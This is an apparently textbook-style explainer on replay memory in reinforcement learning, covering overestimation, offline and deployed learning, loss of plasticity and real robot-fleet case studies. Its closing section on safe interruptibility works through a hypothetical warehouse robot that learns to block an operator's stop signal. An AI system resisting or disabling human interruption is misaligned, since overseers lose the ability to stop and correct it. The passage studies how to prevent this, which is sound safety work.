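Value estimates did not grow without bound in any run, but 61% of runs using standard Q-learning without a target network showed soft divergence, compared with about 10% for double Q-learning, a variant with a target network and a correction for overestimation. Bootstrapping after ten steps of reward instead of one cut the rate for standard Q-learning from 94% to 21%. Strong prioritisation of surprising transitions raised the rate from 52% to 77% for standard Q-learning and from 2% to 23% for double Q-learning. Larger networks diverged more often than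 small ones under standard Q-learning, although the researchers had expected the opposite.

DQN's value estimates often rose above a million and then returned to a plausible size. This recovery is reassuring in an emulator, but a deployed robot would act on the wrong estimates in the meantime. Agents with unrealistic values usually played worse, though some did well with estimates around 1,000 because they still ranked the actions roughly correctly.

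### Why the highest estimate tends to be too high

Even stable estimates can be systematically wrong. Suppose the robot can approach its charger in four ways, each with a true value of 0.5. Each estimate has an independent error of +0.1 or −0.1 with equal probability, so each is right on average. The highest of the four is 0.6 unless all four errors are negative, which happens once in 16 times. Its average is therefore

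(15/16) × 0.6 + (1/16) × 0.4 = 0.5875

The maximum selects the estimate with the most positive error. Bootstrapping then passes the excess of 0.0875 to the previous step, where another maximum adds more. If every step in a long task adds the same excess and γ is 0.9, the total tends toward 0.9 × 0.0875 / (1 − 0.9), or about 0.79, which is more than the approaches are worth.

Overestimated values harm the policy when some actions are overestimated more than others, since an equal excess on every action would leave the policy unchanged. The largest overestimates are likely to be for actions that the memory barely covers. Suppose the robot has never tried a very sharp turn, and the network, generalising from gentler ones, estimates its value at 0.9. The target for the previous step becomes 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, although the familiar approaches justify only 0.45. The memory has no record of the sharp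 turn that could correct the 0.9, so more replay spreads the error to earlier steps.

If a robot overestimates the value of a sharp turn and learns as it acts, it will probably try the turn, fail, and record the failure, so it corrects the estimate only by making a real mistake. If the company instead trains a copy on stored data between weekly releases, the copy can't try the turn and can't get this correction during training. A safety rule that forbids sharp turns also prevents the correction, and the overestimate still inflates the training targets unless the company excludes forbidden actions from the maximum used to compute them.

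### Paired estimates and penalties

Double Q-learning reduces the bias from taking a maximum by using one estimate to choose the action and another to evaluate it:

y = r + γQ₂(s′, a*), where a* is the action with the highest Q₁(s′,a)

In the charger example, the approach with the highest Q₁ value is usually one that Q₁ overestimates by 0.1. If Q₂'s errors are independent of Q₁'s, Q₂ is as likely to underestimate that approach as to overestimate it, so on average the target uses the correct value of 0.5.

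Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver introduced Double DQN in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-Learning* after finding that DQN substantially overestimated values in some Atari games. Double DQN uses the target network as the second estimate, which avoids training another network. But the target network is an older copy of the main one and shares many of its errors. In *Deep Double Q-learning*, Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) found that Double DQN still overestimated values in 56 of 57 Atari games. They trained two sets of estimates that evaluate each other's choices, using different batches but sharing most of the network. This reduced overestimation in 42 games and improved play in 47.

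Making the two networks more independent did not always help. Fully separate networks often underestimated values and improved on Double DQN by 23% overall, compared with 31% for the shared version. Giving each separate network its own replay memory lowered the estimates further and substantially harmed play, perhaps because each network learned from less varied data. A company has to measure both the accuracy of an agent's value estimates and the quality of its decisions, even though the two are related.

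Paired estimates also do little to prevent an error in the sharp turn's value, because both learn from the same memory and may both extrapolate to 0.9. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021) describes two common responses: keep the policy close to the actions in the data, or lower the values of actions outside it. A penalty of 0.6 would cut the sharp turn's estimate from 0.9 to 0.3, below the estimates for the familiar approaches.

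The penalty applies to unfamiliar actions whether they are good or bad. If the sharp turn is actually worth 0.8, the robot will still avoid it. This caution suits a copy that trains without any chance to test its estimates, but it becomes a handicap after release, when the robot could try the action under supervision and learn its value.

### Implicit Q-Learning

Kostrikov and colleagues' own method, Implicit Q-Learning, avoids the question by never using the value of an unseen action in a target. It learns a separate estimate, V(s), of what the better actions in the memory are worth. The two updates reduce these losses:

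L_V = |τ − 1(u < 0)| × u², with u = Q⁻(s,a) − V(s)

L_Q = (r + γV(s′) − Q(s,a))²

The term 1(u < 0) equals 1 when the action is worth less than V(s) and 0 otherwise. With τ = 0.9, an action that is better than V(s) therefore counts nine times as much as one that is worse by the same amount. This weighting makes V(s) an expectile of the action values, and raises it towards the values of the best actions in the memory.

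Suppose the memory contains three approaches to the charger equally often, with Q-values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. With τ = 0.5, V(s) is their ordinary average, 0.5. With τ = 0.9, it settles where the weighted pulls balance:

0.9 × (0.8 − V) = 0.1 × [(V − 0.2) + (V − 0.5)]

which gives V ≈ 0.72. With τ = 0.99 it is about 0.79. It never passes 0.8, and the imaginary 0.9 for the sharp turn never enters the calculation.

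Endpoint Replay uses a similar asymmetric loss and, as shown earlier, can overvalue actions that succeeded by luck. Implicit Q-Learning largely avoids this by training Q(s,a) with an ordinary squared error, so an approach that succeeds half the time gets a value of 0.5. It applies the asymmetric loss only when fitting V(s) to these Q-values, which makes V(s) favour the better actions. Errors in Q can still inflate V(s), so the method also uses the lower of two Q-estimates.

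To obtain a policy, the learner imitates the stored actions, weighting each by exp(β(Q − V)). With β = 10 and V = 0.72, the best approach gets a weight of about 2.2 and the worst about 0.006, so the robot copies the best of what it has done. It can also combine good parts of different attempts, because values pass from step to step. On simulated mazes that required this, Kostrikov and colleagues improved significantly on earlier methods.

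*Post-Hoc Critic Comparison and Adaptive Routing via Split-Point Analysis* (2026) points out that the best τ often depends on the task and the data, which makes tuning hard for a team that can't test the policy in the real world. A high τ makes V(s) depend on a few records, so a faulty reward among them does more harm.

### Mixing pre-release and deployed experience

A company usually starts with some data, such as demonstrations, test runs and perhaps the logs of an older robot. If it loads all of this into the replay memory and adds new experience as it arrives, uniform sampling will rarely draw the new records at first. With a million old records and 1,000 new ones, a new record appears in a batch of 32 only about once every 31 batches.

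*Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (Ball, Smith and colleagues, 2023) introduces RLPD, a method that stores old data and new transitions separately and draws equally from both for every batch. RLPD starts with an untrained network and learns from both stores at once, so it needs no separate training phase on the old data. It also makes several updates per new transition and averages the policy's objective over ten value networks.

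On its own, equal sampling sometimes made the values diverge. Ball and colleagues fixed this with layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network so that no estimate can exceed the size of the final layer's weights:

|Q(s,a)| ≤ ‖w‖

The limit also applies to unfamiliar actions, but it doesn't push their values below those of familiar ones. The agent is still free to try them, which makes sense when it can collect new data.

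Across 21 simulated tasks, RLPD matched or beat the best earlier methods, and it often caught up with pretrained agents within about 10,000 new steps. In one test, it beat earlier methods on robot-hand tasks with only 22 human demonstrations, but without layer normalisation it made no progress on any of them. Taking the lower of two value estimates, a common way to limit overestimation, made results worse on a large maze and a walking task.

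When the old data were plentiful but mediocre, loading them into the same memory as the new data helped the agent at first and then held it back. Sampling equally from separate old and new memories kept the early gain and matched the final performance of an agent that learned only from new data. Other proportions also worked, but half and half was the best compromise between speed, stability and final performance. Real robots have since used RLPD, which is the core algorithm of *SERL* (2024), a software package for robot learning. *Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a variant of Implicit Q-Learning on a mix of data from a fixed pre-release store and a growing deployed one, and reached an average success rate of 95% on 16 real robots.

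These experiments assume that the old data still describe the task. If charger 4 breaks, half of every batch still comes from a pre-release store full of successful dockings there. If docking at charger 4 appears equally often in both stores, with a reward of 1 in the old records and 0 in the new ones, its estimated value settles at 0.5, however much new experience arrives. With a single first-in, first-out memory, the old records would eventually disappear. A company that keeps a permanent store needs to remove outdated records from it or gradually reduce its share of each batch.

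### When the network stops learning

Training on old data can also affect the network in ways that later training on better data doesn't undo. Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, using the replay-based method SAC on a simulated four-legged robot. They collected 100 transitions, made 100,000 updates on them and then resumed normal training. The agent had not recovered after almost a million new transitions. This experiment was more extreme than normal practice, but training all night on a new robot's first hour of experience is a milder version of the same mistake.

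In a further test, an agent that made nine updates per step performed badly, but a fresh network given the same replay memory learned quickly. This showed that the data was good enough and that the old network had lost the ability to learn from it.

Wu, Tang and colleagues (2026) offer a partial explanation in *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity*. In a memory that keeps everything, the newest of k episodes has only 1/k of the influence on the network. They counter this by giving each record a sampling weight of max(w_min, 1 − age/T), which falls steadily to a minimum as the record ages. This improved learning with three replay-based methods. The argument applies best to growing memories and reservoirs, because a full first-in, first-out memory already gives new data a constant share.

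Networks trained without replay can also lose the ability to learn. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained networks on a long series of image tasks, each requiring them to tell two kinds of object apart. By the 2,000th task, networks that had reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks did about as well as a simple linear model, or worse. This differs from catastrophic forgetting, because the researchers tested the networks on each new task right after training on it.

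In reinforcement learning tests with PPO, which keeps no replay memory, a simulated ant-like robot had to adapt to a change in floor friction every two million steps. It did well until the first change and then got steadily worse. Even with constant friction, performance rose for about three million steps and then collapsed, and by 20 million steps the robot was failing in every episode. This shows that long training can ruin a deployed policy even when the environment stays the same, but not how often that happens to agents with a replay memory.

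*SingularClip* (2026) describes three mechanisms that hinder learning. Some units become dormant, producing almost no output for any input, and they stay dormant because the learning signal passing through them disappears. Updates left over from earlier tasks can also conflict with the current one. Finally, each update has less effect as the parameters grow. If their overall size increases fivefold, the same learning rate has about a fifth of the effect.

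It is hard to predict how much of this will occur in a given deployment. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) found that dormant units increased under PPO in many settings, but two environments produced almost none. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) argues that most experiments use abrupt changes and that gradual changes do less damage. On that evidence, slow wear on the robot's wheels is a smaller threat to its ability to learn than frequent changes to the warehouse layout.

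### Resets and the drop that follows

Nikishin and colleagues' remedy is to periodically reset some or all of the network's layers to new random parameters while keeping the replay memory. Resetting SAC every 200,000 steps raised its typical score on simulated control tasks from 501 to 656. Resetting only the last layer of an Atari agent raised its score from 0.380 to 0.478, on a scale where 1 is human performance. Resets helped less on tasks the agent already learned well. On one running task, they brought no major benefit and briefly lowered performance each time.

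In simulation, SAC recovered from the drop within a few thousand steps because it could relearn from the memory. Emptying the memory as well was highly damaging.

A warehouse robot that acts every ten seconds needs more than eight hours for 3,000 steps, and it would dock like an untrained robot for much of that time. The fleet of 1,000 robots would collect 3,000 transitions in 30 seconds, but the agent also has to learn from them to recover. The SAC agent made 32 updates per step in these runs, so 3,000 steps correspond to 96,000 updates. At one update a second, these would take almost 27 hours, and every robot would be affected at once.

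The company can avoid most of this by keeping the current checkpoint in use while it resets and retrains a copy, then releasing the copy only when it performs at least as well. This is an advantage of keeping a memory, since a purely streaming agent has no records from which to rebuild a network. But the copy can relearn only what the memory still contains. The current network may still be able to handle the December rush long after the records of it have gone, and a full reset erases that ability. Before each reset, the company should check that its protected store covers such cases.

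Smaller resets cause less disruption. Dohare and colleagues' method, continual backpropagation, gives new random parameters to a tiny fraction of the least-used units at each step. Together with a slight pull on all parameters towards zero, it largely preserved the ant's ability to adapt.

Resetting whole units can still destabilise a policy, however. McCutcheon, Chatzaroulas and Fallah (2026), in *Calibrated Partial Resets*, therefore move each unit only part of the way back:

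new weights = (1 − r) × old weights + r × fresh random weights

The fraction r is largest for units that contribute little to learning. (This applies to a unit's incoming weights, while its outgoing weights simply shrink by the same fraction.) Over 400 million steps on a floor with changing friction, theirs was the only method tested that never suffered a lasting collapse in any of 15 runs. That test used PPO. The researchers also tried a series of ten robot-arm tasks with SAC, which does use replay:

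| Method | Average score | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Partial resets | 0.231 | 0.200 |
| Continual backpropagation | 0.204 | 0.100 |
| ReDo (resets dormant units) | 0.199 | 0.137 |
| Standard training with the Adam optimiser | 0.147 | 0.167 |

Both methods that reset whole units performed better than standard training on average but worse at the end. The final differences are uncertain because each method had only five runs, but they are still a good reason to test a reset method on the actual task, since a method that preserves a network's ability to learn can also make it perform worse.

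### Warning signs to log

Several of these failures show up in the learner's metrics before the robot's behaviour visibly changes. The logs should separate results by checkpoint and by kind of situation, since a normal average can hide estimates that have diverged at one charger.

| Warning sign | How to measure it | Possible false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates above the achievable return | Compare the largest estimate with the highest return the rewards allow | Someone changed the reward scale and did not update the limit |
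| Estimates above actual returns | Subtract the discounted return from the estimate on completed attempts | The robot took deliberately exploratory actions, or a person intervened |
| Rising errors on old cases | Test each checkpoint on a fixed set of old records that the learner never trains on | The world changed, so the old records are now wrong |
| Inactive units | Count units whose average output is below 10% of their layer's average | The network has had many inactive units since before training |
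| Growing parameters | Track the overall size of each layer's weights | The network is still early in training |

The limit in the top row depends on the task. If the robot earns a single reward of 1 for docking at the end and 0 for everything else, no estimate should exceed 1. If it can earn up to 1 at every step and γ is 0.99, the limit is 100. An estimate can be badly wrong without exceeding the limit, so the comparison with actual returns is more informative. Nagarajan and colleagues used this comparison to measure overestimation in separate test episodes.

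For old cases, the temporal-difference error alone can be misleading because both estimates in it may be wrong. With a discount factor of 0.9, if Q(A) is 0.54, Q(B) is 0.6 and the step from A to B gives no reward, the error is 0.9 × 0.6 − 0.54 = 0, even if B's true value is only 0.1. When a stored attempt ran to its end, the company should also compare the estimates with the return that followed, though an older policy may have produced that return.

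Counts of dormant units are the least conclusive of these signs. In *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution*, networks trained by evolutionary methods had no more dormant units than untrained networks of the same shape, which already had many in some environments. A rise from the robot's own starting count is therefore more informative than the count itself.

If the signs are ambiguous, the company can repeat Nikishin and colleagues' test with the fresh network. The company trains a new network and a copy of the current one on the same memory, then compares them on cases that neither was trained on. If the new network does clearly better, the records are still useful and the current network has stopped learning from them. If both do badly, the company should look for the problem in the records or the rewards, because a reset would not help.

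## A worked case: robot fleets that share one memory

In 2026, two research teams that included the robot maker AGIBOT ran nearly the whole loop on real robots. Each fleet sent its experience to a shared memory, a central learner used it to improve the policy, and the robots then ran the updated policy. Sharing helps because a fleet gathers experience much faster than one robot, and a failure at one station can improve behaviour at all the others.

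### Earlier fleets

In *QT-Opt*, Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues (2018) trained seven robot arms to pick up objects. The arms made more than 580,000 attempts over several weeks, and a replay memory combined attempts saved on disk with new ones as they arrived. The method was a form of Q-learning without a separate policy network. To choose a movement, the robot scored 64 random candidates with its Q-values, drew 64 more that resembled the best six, and chose from those. The robots successfully grasped unfamiliar objects 96% of the time. The system labeled each attempt automatically by having the robot drop whatever it was holding and using a camera to check whether anything had fallen.

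*Deep RL at Scale* (Herzog, Rao and colleagues, 2023) describes the use of a successor of this method in three office buildings, where 23 mobile robots moved misplaced rubbish into the right bins. The project ran for 24 months and produced 9,527 hours of robot experience. Each week, the robots collected data, the learner trained on everything gathered so far, and the team used an offline test to choose which checkpoint to release. People labelled the attempts. The robots could reach only within a box around the bins, and they stopped moving if the force at the wrist exceeded 7 newtons.

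On difficult test scenes, adding real experience to simulated experience raised the share of objects sorted correctly from 67% to 84%. Results with office workers' own rubbish were more modest. The robots cut the weight of misplaced waste by 53% and 52% in two quiet periods during the pandemic, and by 39% once the offices were busier. The drop suggests that the test scenes were easier than real use, but it doesn't show that the policy got worse, since the bins in busier offices held more varied and awkward waste. The training data included 540,000 attempts by 20 robots in a practice room, but only 32,500 from the offices.

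### Collecting first and training later

The company Physical Intelligence has used a similar cycle with a vision-language-action model, a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) call their method RECAP in *π\*0.6*. The robots collect a batch of attempts, the team retrains the model, and the robots collect another batch.

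RECAP's value network predicts how many steps remain before the task succeeds, and counts a failure as a very large number of steps. It learns from how each recorded attempt ended, so it doesn't bootstrap. Suppose it predicts 100 remaining steps, and ten steps later it predicts 80. The robot is ten steps ahead of the earlier prediction, so the training program labels the action as positive. The policy trains on both good and bad actions, with the label as an extra input, and during deployment it always receives the positive label.

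On two of the hardest tasks, folding varied laundry and making espresso, RECAP more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. It could also remove a specific mistake. A robot that had often folded a shirt with its collar facing down succeeded 97% of the time after two rounds of 600 attempts each. But output on a box-assembly task fell after the first round before doubling after the second. One policy made espresso for 13 hours straight, which shows that a trained policy can be reliable, but it wasn't learning during that time.

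Each round restarts from the pre-trained model and trains on all the data for the task, because Amin and colleagues found that this helped avoid drift over repeated rounds. A company using this method always has a fixed policy to test before release. The drawback is that a robot keeps making the same mistake until the next round.

### Two memories and one policy

Learning While Deploying, which AGIBOT and its partners published in May 2026, removes most of that delay. Wang and colleagues trained a single policy for eight tasks on 16 two-armed robots. Four tasks involve restocking a grocery shop. The other four, which usually take three to five minutes each, are brewing tea, making juice, mixing a cocktail and packing shoes.

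The first memory is fixed and holds 652.5 hours of experience from before release: 336.6 hours of human demonstrations, 128 hours of attempts by older policies, and 187.9 hours in which people deliberately explored ways the tasks could go wrong. About 35% of this experience is failure, which a value learner can use but a robot that only imitates should not copy. The policy and the value networks train on this memory first.

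The second memory starts empty and fills with deployed experience. From then on, the system repeats five steps:

1. The robot produces a chunk of 30 movements, about one second's worth, carries it out and then looks again.
2. If an operator sees that the attempt needs correcting, they take over. The memory stores their movements as ordinary transitions.
3. When the attempt ends, the last step earns a reward of 1 for success. Every other step earns 0, and so does the last step of a failure.
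4. The robot uploads the whole attempt, and the learner trains on batches drawn about equally from the two memories.
5. After every 50 training steps, the learner sends the new policy to all the robots, which load it between attempts.

An existing system, described in *SOP* (2026), connects the robots. It had previously trained fleets with RECAP and with imitation of human corrections. In an eight-hour run, a finished attempt typically reached the learner in 41 seconds, and a new policy reached a robot in 38. Each experiment lasted four hours and collected about 60 robot-hours. By the end, the learner was sampling each hour of deployed experience about 11 times as often as each hour of older data.

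The reward is very sparse. A four-minute task has 7,200 steps, so with a discount factor of 0.99, a success at the end would be worth almost nothing at the start. Wang and colleagues use a discount factor of 0.9999, which makes the success worth about 0.49. In the first stage, they also use ten recorded chunks before relying on a value estimate, which carries rewards back faster on long tasks. During deployment they use only one chunk, because longer stretches worked less well. They suggest that a longer stretch may mix the robot's actions with a person's takeover, which can distort the value estimate for the robot's earlier actions.

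### Bootstrapping from the better outcomes

The value method builds on Implicit Q-Learning, which estimates what the better stored actions in a situation are worth. Wang and colleagues replace that single estimate with a distribution over 201 possible values, from −0.1 to 1.1. The network learns how often the stored actions in a situation have each value, and the learner then bootstraps from a quantile of this distribution:

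target = reward during the chunk + γ³⁰ × (τ-quantile of the values in the next situation)

The τ-quantile is the lowest value such that at least a fraction τ of the stored actions have that value or less. Suppose that, when the robot is about to pour tea, 70% of the stored actions have a value of 0.2 and 30% have a value of 0.9. The average is 0.41, which describes neither group. The 0.8-quantile is 0.9, and using it to update the values of earlier steps teaches the robot that this situation is good to reach, provided that it then pours in the better way.

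The learner chooses a lower quantile when it is less certain:

τ = τ₀ − 0.3H

H measures how spread out the distribution is, from 0 when all the weight is on one value to 1 when the weight is even across all 201. The starting level τ₀ is 0.6 before deployment and 0.9 during it, and τ has upper and lower limits. In the tea example, H is about 0.12, so τ is about 0.57 before deployment, which gives a target of 0.2, and about 0.87 during deployment, which gives a target of 0.9.

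So the method protects rare successes mainly during deployment. Before deployment, τ averaged 0.52, close to the median. Even during deployment, if only 5% of the stored actions had the higher value, the target would still be 0.2. As in Implicit Q-Learning, the optimism applies more to the choice of action than to luck.

### Turning values into movements

The policy generates each chunk of arm movements by refining random numbers in several steps. The critic, the network that estimates Q-values, provides a signal for how to change a finished chunk to raise its value. Passing this signal back through every refinement step takes a lot of computation in a large model and is unstable. Wang and colleagues instead use a technique called adjoint matching, which converts the signal into a separate correction for each step and trains the policy to make those corrections.

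The policy that this training aims for is

new probability ∝ reference probability × exp(Q/λ)

The reference is a frozen copy of the policy that learned only from demonstrations, and λ is 2. If the reference would produce two chunks equally often, and their values are 0.9 and 0.5, the new policy should choose the better one exp(0.4/2) ≈ 1.22 times as often, or about 55% to 45%. This preference is slight, but it applies to each of the roughly 240 chunks the robot chooses in a four-minute task.

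Staying close to the reference also limits the damage from bad value estimates. The value targets use only stored actions, but at this stage the critic scores newly generated movements, some of which may be unlike anything in either memory. To limit changes to the policy further, only the part that generates movements is updated during deployment, while the part that interprets images and instructions stays frozen.

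### What four hours of learning achieved

The table compares five policies. The first learned only from demonstrations, and the second used RECAP. The third used HG-DAgger, in which people take over when needed and the robot learns by imitation. The last two are Learning While Deploying before and after its four hours of deployment.

| Task | Demonstrations | RECAP | HG-DAgger | Before deployment | After deployment |
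|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restocking shelves | 0.70 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Correcting misplaced items | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Restocking a freezer | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Restocking an open cooler | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Brewing tea | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| Making juice | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| Mixing a cocktail | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
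| Packing shoes | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Average | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.95 |

Wang and colleagues call the final average a 95% success rate, but it combines two kinds of score. For the shop tasks, the score is the share of attempts that succeeded. For the long tasks, evaluators gave each of five to eight sub-steps a mark of 1, 0.5 or 0 and averaged the marks, so a robot can score well on the tea task without serving the tea. If a task had six sub-steps and each succeeded independently 91% of the time, only 57% of attempts would complete all six. Because retries and small flaws earn half marks, readers can't work out the completion rate from the average.

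The improvement on long tasks is still substantial. Their average rose from 0.79 to 0.91 during deployment, and the robots took about 24 seconds less per attempt than the policy trained on demonstrations. The cause is harder to identify because the deployed stage added new experience, added more training, and raised τ₀ from 0.6 to 0.9. Training a copy for another four hours on the fixed memory, with the higher τ₀, would have helped to separate these effects.

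The comparison with other methods has a similar problem, because they trained on different data. RECAP collected about 120 robot-hours of new experience, twice as much as Learning While Deploying, but neither it nor HG-DAgger trained on the 316 hours of older attempts and deliberate failures. The best evidence for the value method comes from a test in which Wang and colleagues replaced the distribution with Implicit Q-Learning's single estimate and changed little else. The final score on long tasks was then 0.78 instead of 0.91, about the same as RECAP's 0.77.

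### Learning from successes alone

A second system, Collective Experience Learning, trains a fleet with replay but no value estimates. *Learning from Fleet Experience*, published in October 2026 by a team from Tsinghua University, AGIBOT and Infinigence AI, describes tests with up to 96 robots. Each task has its own policy, which first learns from human demonstrations and corrections. After that, people only label attempts as successes or failures, reset the scene and watch for danger.

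The replay memory keeps recent successful attempts, about three hours of them for every four robots, and the policy learns to imitate the stored actions. It never imitates a failed attempt. Instead, each failure helps to decide which successes the policy practises, through a process called failure-guided retrieval:

1. The system takes up to three seconds of the failed attempt, ending a third of a second before it stopped.
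2. It turns each moment into a list of numbers that describes the camera images and the positions of the robot's joints.
3. It searches every stored success for the stretch that matches best, allowing for differences in speed.
4. It keeps the ten closest matches and adds a second of action before and after each one.
5. It makes the learner more likely to draw actions from those stretches.

If a robot drops the lid while closing a phone box, for example, the policy gets more practice on successful lid closures, including those by other robots. The sampling weight of each stored action chunk changes after every retrieval:

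w ← 0.88w + (share of the chunk inside a retrieved stretch)

A new chunk starts with a weight of 0.5. Its weight rises to 1.44 if it lies wholly inside a retrieved stretch and falls to 0.44 if it is unmatched. The learner then draws a matched chunk about three times as often as an unmatched one. Prioritised replay makes a similar adjustment using temporal-difference errors, which this system doesn't have.

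The table shows success rates before and after this stage, with the largest fleet used for each task. Each figure comes from 120 trials, split between two robots that had supplied no training data.

| Task | Robots used in training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging flowers | 16 | 98.3% | 99.2% |
| Folding clothes | 16 | 85.8% | 98.3% |
| Charging a phone | 16 | 60.0% | 97.5% |
| Assembling a stool | 32 | 81.7% | 93.3% |
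| Packaging a phone | 96 | 79.2% | 98.3% |

These are complete successes under strict rules, so they are easier to interpret than the averages from Learning While Deploying. On phone packaging, six people controlling the robots remotely succeeded in only 75% of their trials.

Training with smaller fleets sometimes made the policy worse. On phone packaging, success fell from 79.2% to 50.8% with four robots and 70.8% with eight, but rose to 86.7% with 16, 92.5% with 32 and 95.0% with 64. Every robot collected experience for the same length of time, so larger fleets supplied both more attempts and more varied ones, and the test can't show which mattered more. A company with only a handful of robots can't count on getting the results of a fleet of 96.

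### What replay and value learning each contribute

Collective Experience Learning shows that a fleet can become very reliable at a single task without learning values, provided that it already succeeds fairly often. Replay spreads each robot's successes to the others, but the results depend heavily on which successes are replayed. In the 16-robot phone-packaging test, replacing failure-guided retrieval with uniform sampling of successes cut the success rate from 86.7% to 64.2%, well below the policy's starting level. Training on more successes was not enough, perhaps because routine steps took up most of the training.

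Value learning can get more out of each attempt. Suppose a robot brews the tea correctly and then spills it while serving. Collective Experience Learning uses the last few seconds to find similar successes and discards the rest. Learning While Deploying keeps the whole attempt and can still assign a high value to the brewing because other attempts that reached that point went on to succeed. It can also assign a low value to a clumsy grip in a successful attempt if that grip usually leads to failure, whereas a policy that imitates successes learns to copy the grip. This advantage should grow with task length, which fits the larger gains that Wang and colleagues found on long tasks.

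Value learning carries the risks of bootstrapping, overestimation and faulty credit assignment. Imitation avoids these risks and is simpler to run, but it can discourage a bad action only by training more on other actions. Imitation also has little to learn from when a robot almost never succeeds.

No experiment has compared the two systems directly. *Learning from Fleet Experience* includes a version of RECAP, which learns values and scored 75.0% on phone packaging. But that version had only 458 new attempts and completed one round of training, while the 96-robot fleet made 9,834 attempts in one day. Its score is therefore better evidence about the effect of the amount of data than about whether learning values helps.

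Imitation with failure-guided retrieval could suit the warehouse company if it has a large fleet that already docks well. Value learning makes more sense if the robots do long jobs, have few successes to copy, or have a large archive of failures.

### Conditions the fleets have not faced

Both systems learned for hours at a time with people present. Learning While Deploying had operators who could take over, and the 96-robot run needed people to label each attempt and reset the scene. That fleet finished about 24 attempts a minute. It lost only 1.3% of robot time to 30 faults, but a robot that recovers from a lost network connection may still learn something harmful.

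The short runs also left little time for slower problems to appear. Neither study followed a policy through months of updates, over which a network can lose its ability to learn, or through a lasting change like the broken charger. Half of every batch in Learning While Deploying comes from a store that never changes, which would become a problem if the shop changed its layout. The waste-sorting project ran for two years, but with weekly releases, human labels and a check before each release, so it is weak evidence about a fleet that updates every few minutes without supervision.

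Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their learning method does not explicitly model safety. A robot that serves the tea after nearly hitting someone earns the same reward of 1 as a robot that works carefully, unless the person labelling the attempt counts the near miss as a failure. Physical limits like those on the waste-sorting robots could prevent some of the harm, but they would not train the policy to keep a safe distance from people.

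These gaps matter more as fleets grow. AGIBOT had built 15,000 robots by June 2026 (Jungco, 2026, *AGIBOT Rolls Out 15,000th Robot, Reaching Historic Milestone*). If that many robots shared one memory and each worked at the same pace as a robot in the 96-robot fleet, people would have to label and reset about 3,750 attempts a minute. A fleet of that size would need automatic scoring, but it is much easier to detect from camera images that an object fell from a gripper than to determine whether a robot served tea safely.

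## Human interventions and tampering in the memory

The operators who took over from AGIBOT's robots prevented failures and created training data. When a person stops or corrects an agent, the intervention changes the action recorded in memory, the reward that follows and the situations the agent faces next. An agent can learn from these records to avoid the people who supervise it, or to rely on them. False records can influence what it learns in the same way, and replaying them repeats their effect.

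### The robot and the rain

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a company's warehouse robot that can either sort boxes inside or go outside to carry boxes in. Carrying matters more, so it earns a higher reward. But it rains half the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down and bring it back inside. The company doesn't want these interruptions to change the robot's priorities.

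Suppose sorting is worth 0.6, carrying a box is worth 1, a forced return is worth 0, and there is no discounting. Going outside earns nothing in itself, so its value depends on what follows. Q-learning uses the best next action. Sarsa uses the next action actually taken, even if a person imposed it:

Q-learning: 0 + max(1, 0) = 1

Sarsa: 0 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5

The Q-learning robot goes outside, while the Sarsa robot stays in and sorts. The stops change the Sarsa robot's behaviour because Sarsa's estimate predicts the reward the robot will receive more accurately than Q-learning's does.

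The difference matters more if the robot can prevent the stops. Suppose it can block the operator's signal for a penalty of 0.1 and then carry boxes undisturbed, for a total of 0.9. For the Sarsa robot, this is better than sorting at 0.6 or going outside at 0.5. The Q-learning robot already values going outside at 1, so it has no reason to block the signal.

### What safe interruptibility guarantees

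Orseau and Armstrong model a stop as a temporary change to the agent's policy:

executed policy = θI(s) × stop policy + (1 − θI(s)) × agent's own policy

I(s) is the chance that the stop rule triggers in situation s, and θ is the chance that a triggered stop takes effect. The stop policy is the behavior the person imposes, such as returning inside. An agent is safely interruptible if its own policy approaches the one that would be best if nobody ever stopped it again, even though it learns under such stops.

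They prove that Q-learning has this property and that Sarsa lacks it. Changing Sarsa's update slightly, so that it draws the next action from the agent's own policy instead of using the imposed one, gives Sarsa the property too. In the rain example, the changed version also reaches a value of 1. They prove a weaker result for an idealised agent that learns to act well in any deterministic, computable world. No computer could run this agent, but it is a counterexample to the idea that a sufficiently intelligent agent must resist being shut down.

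The Q-learning proof assumes a finite world in which the agent can get from any situation to any other, a table of values, bounded rewards and suitably shrinking learning rates. It also assumes that the agent tries every action in every situation infinitely often. An agent that people always stop at the same point can't meet this last condition, so θ, the probability that a stop takes effect, has to start below 1 and rise slowly. For example, θ can follow the schedule 1 − 1/√n, where n counts visits to the situation. After 100 visits, one stop in ten would still have no effect, which would be unacceptable for a robot that works near people.

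A more basic limit is that the definition treats stops as external to the task. This fits stops made because of rain, but an operator who stops a robot just before it hits a shelf is reacting to a fault in its behaviour. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the designer has chosen the right reward, and a penalty for collisions would teach the robot to keep clear of shelves. But the stop prevents the collision, so the memory never records the penalty, and a robot that also ignores the stop will head for the shelf again.

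### Which methods respond to being stopped

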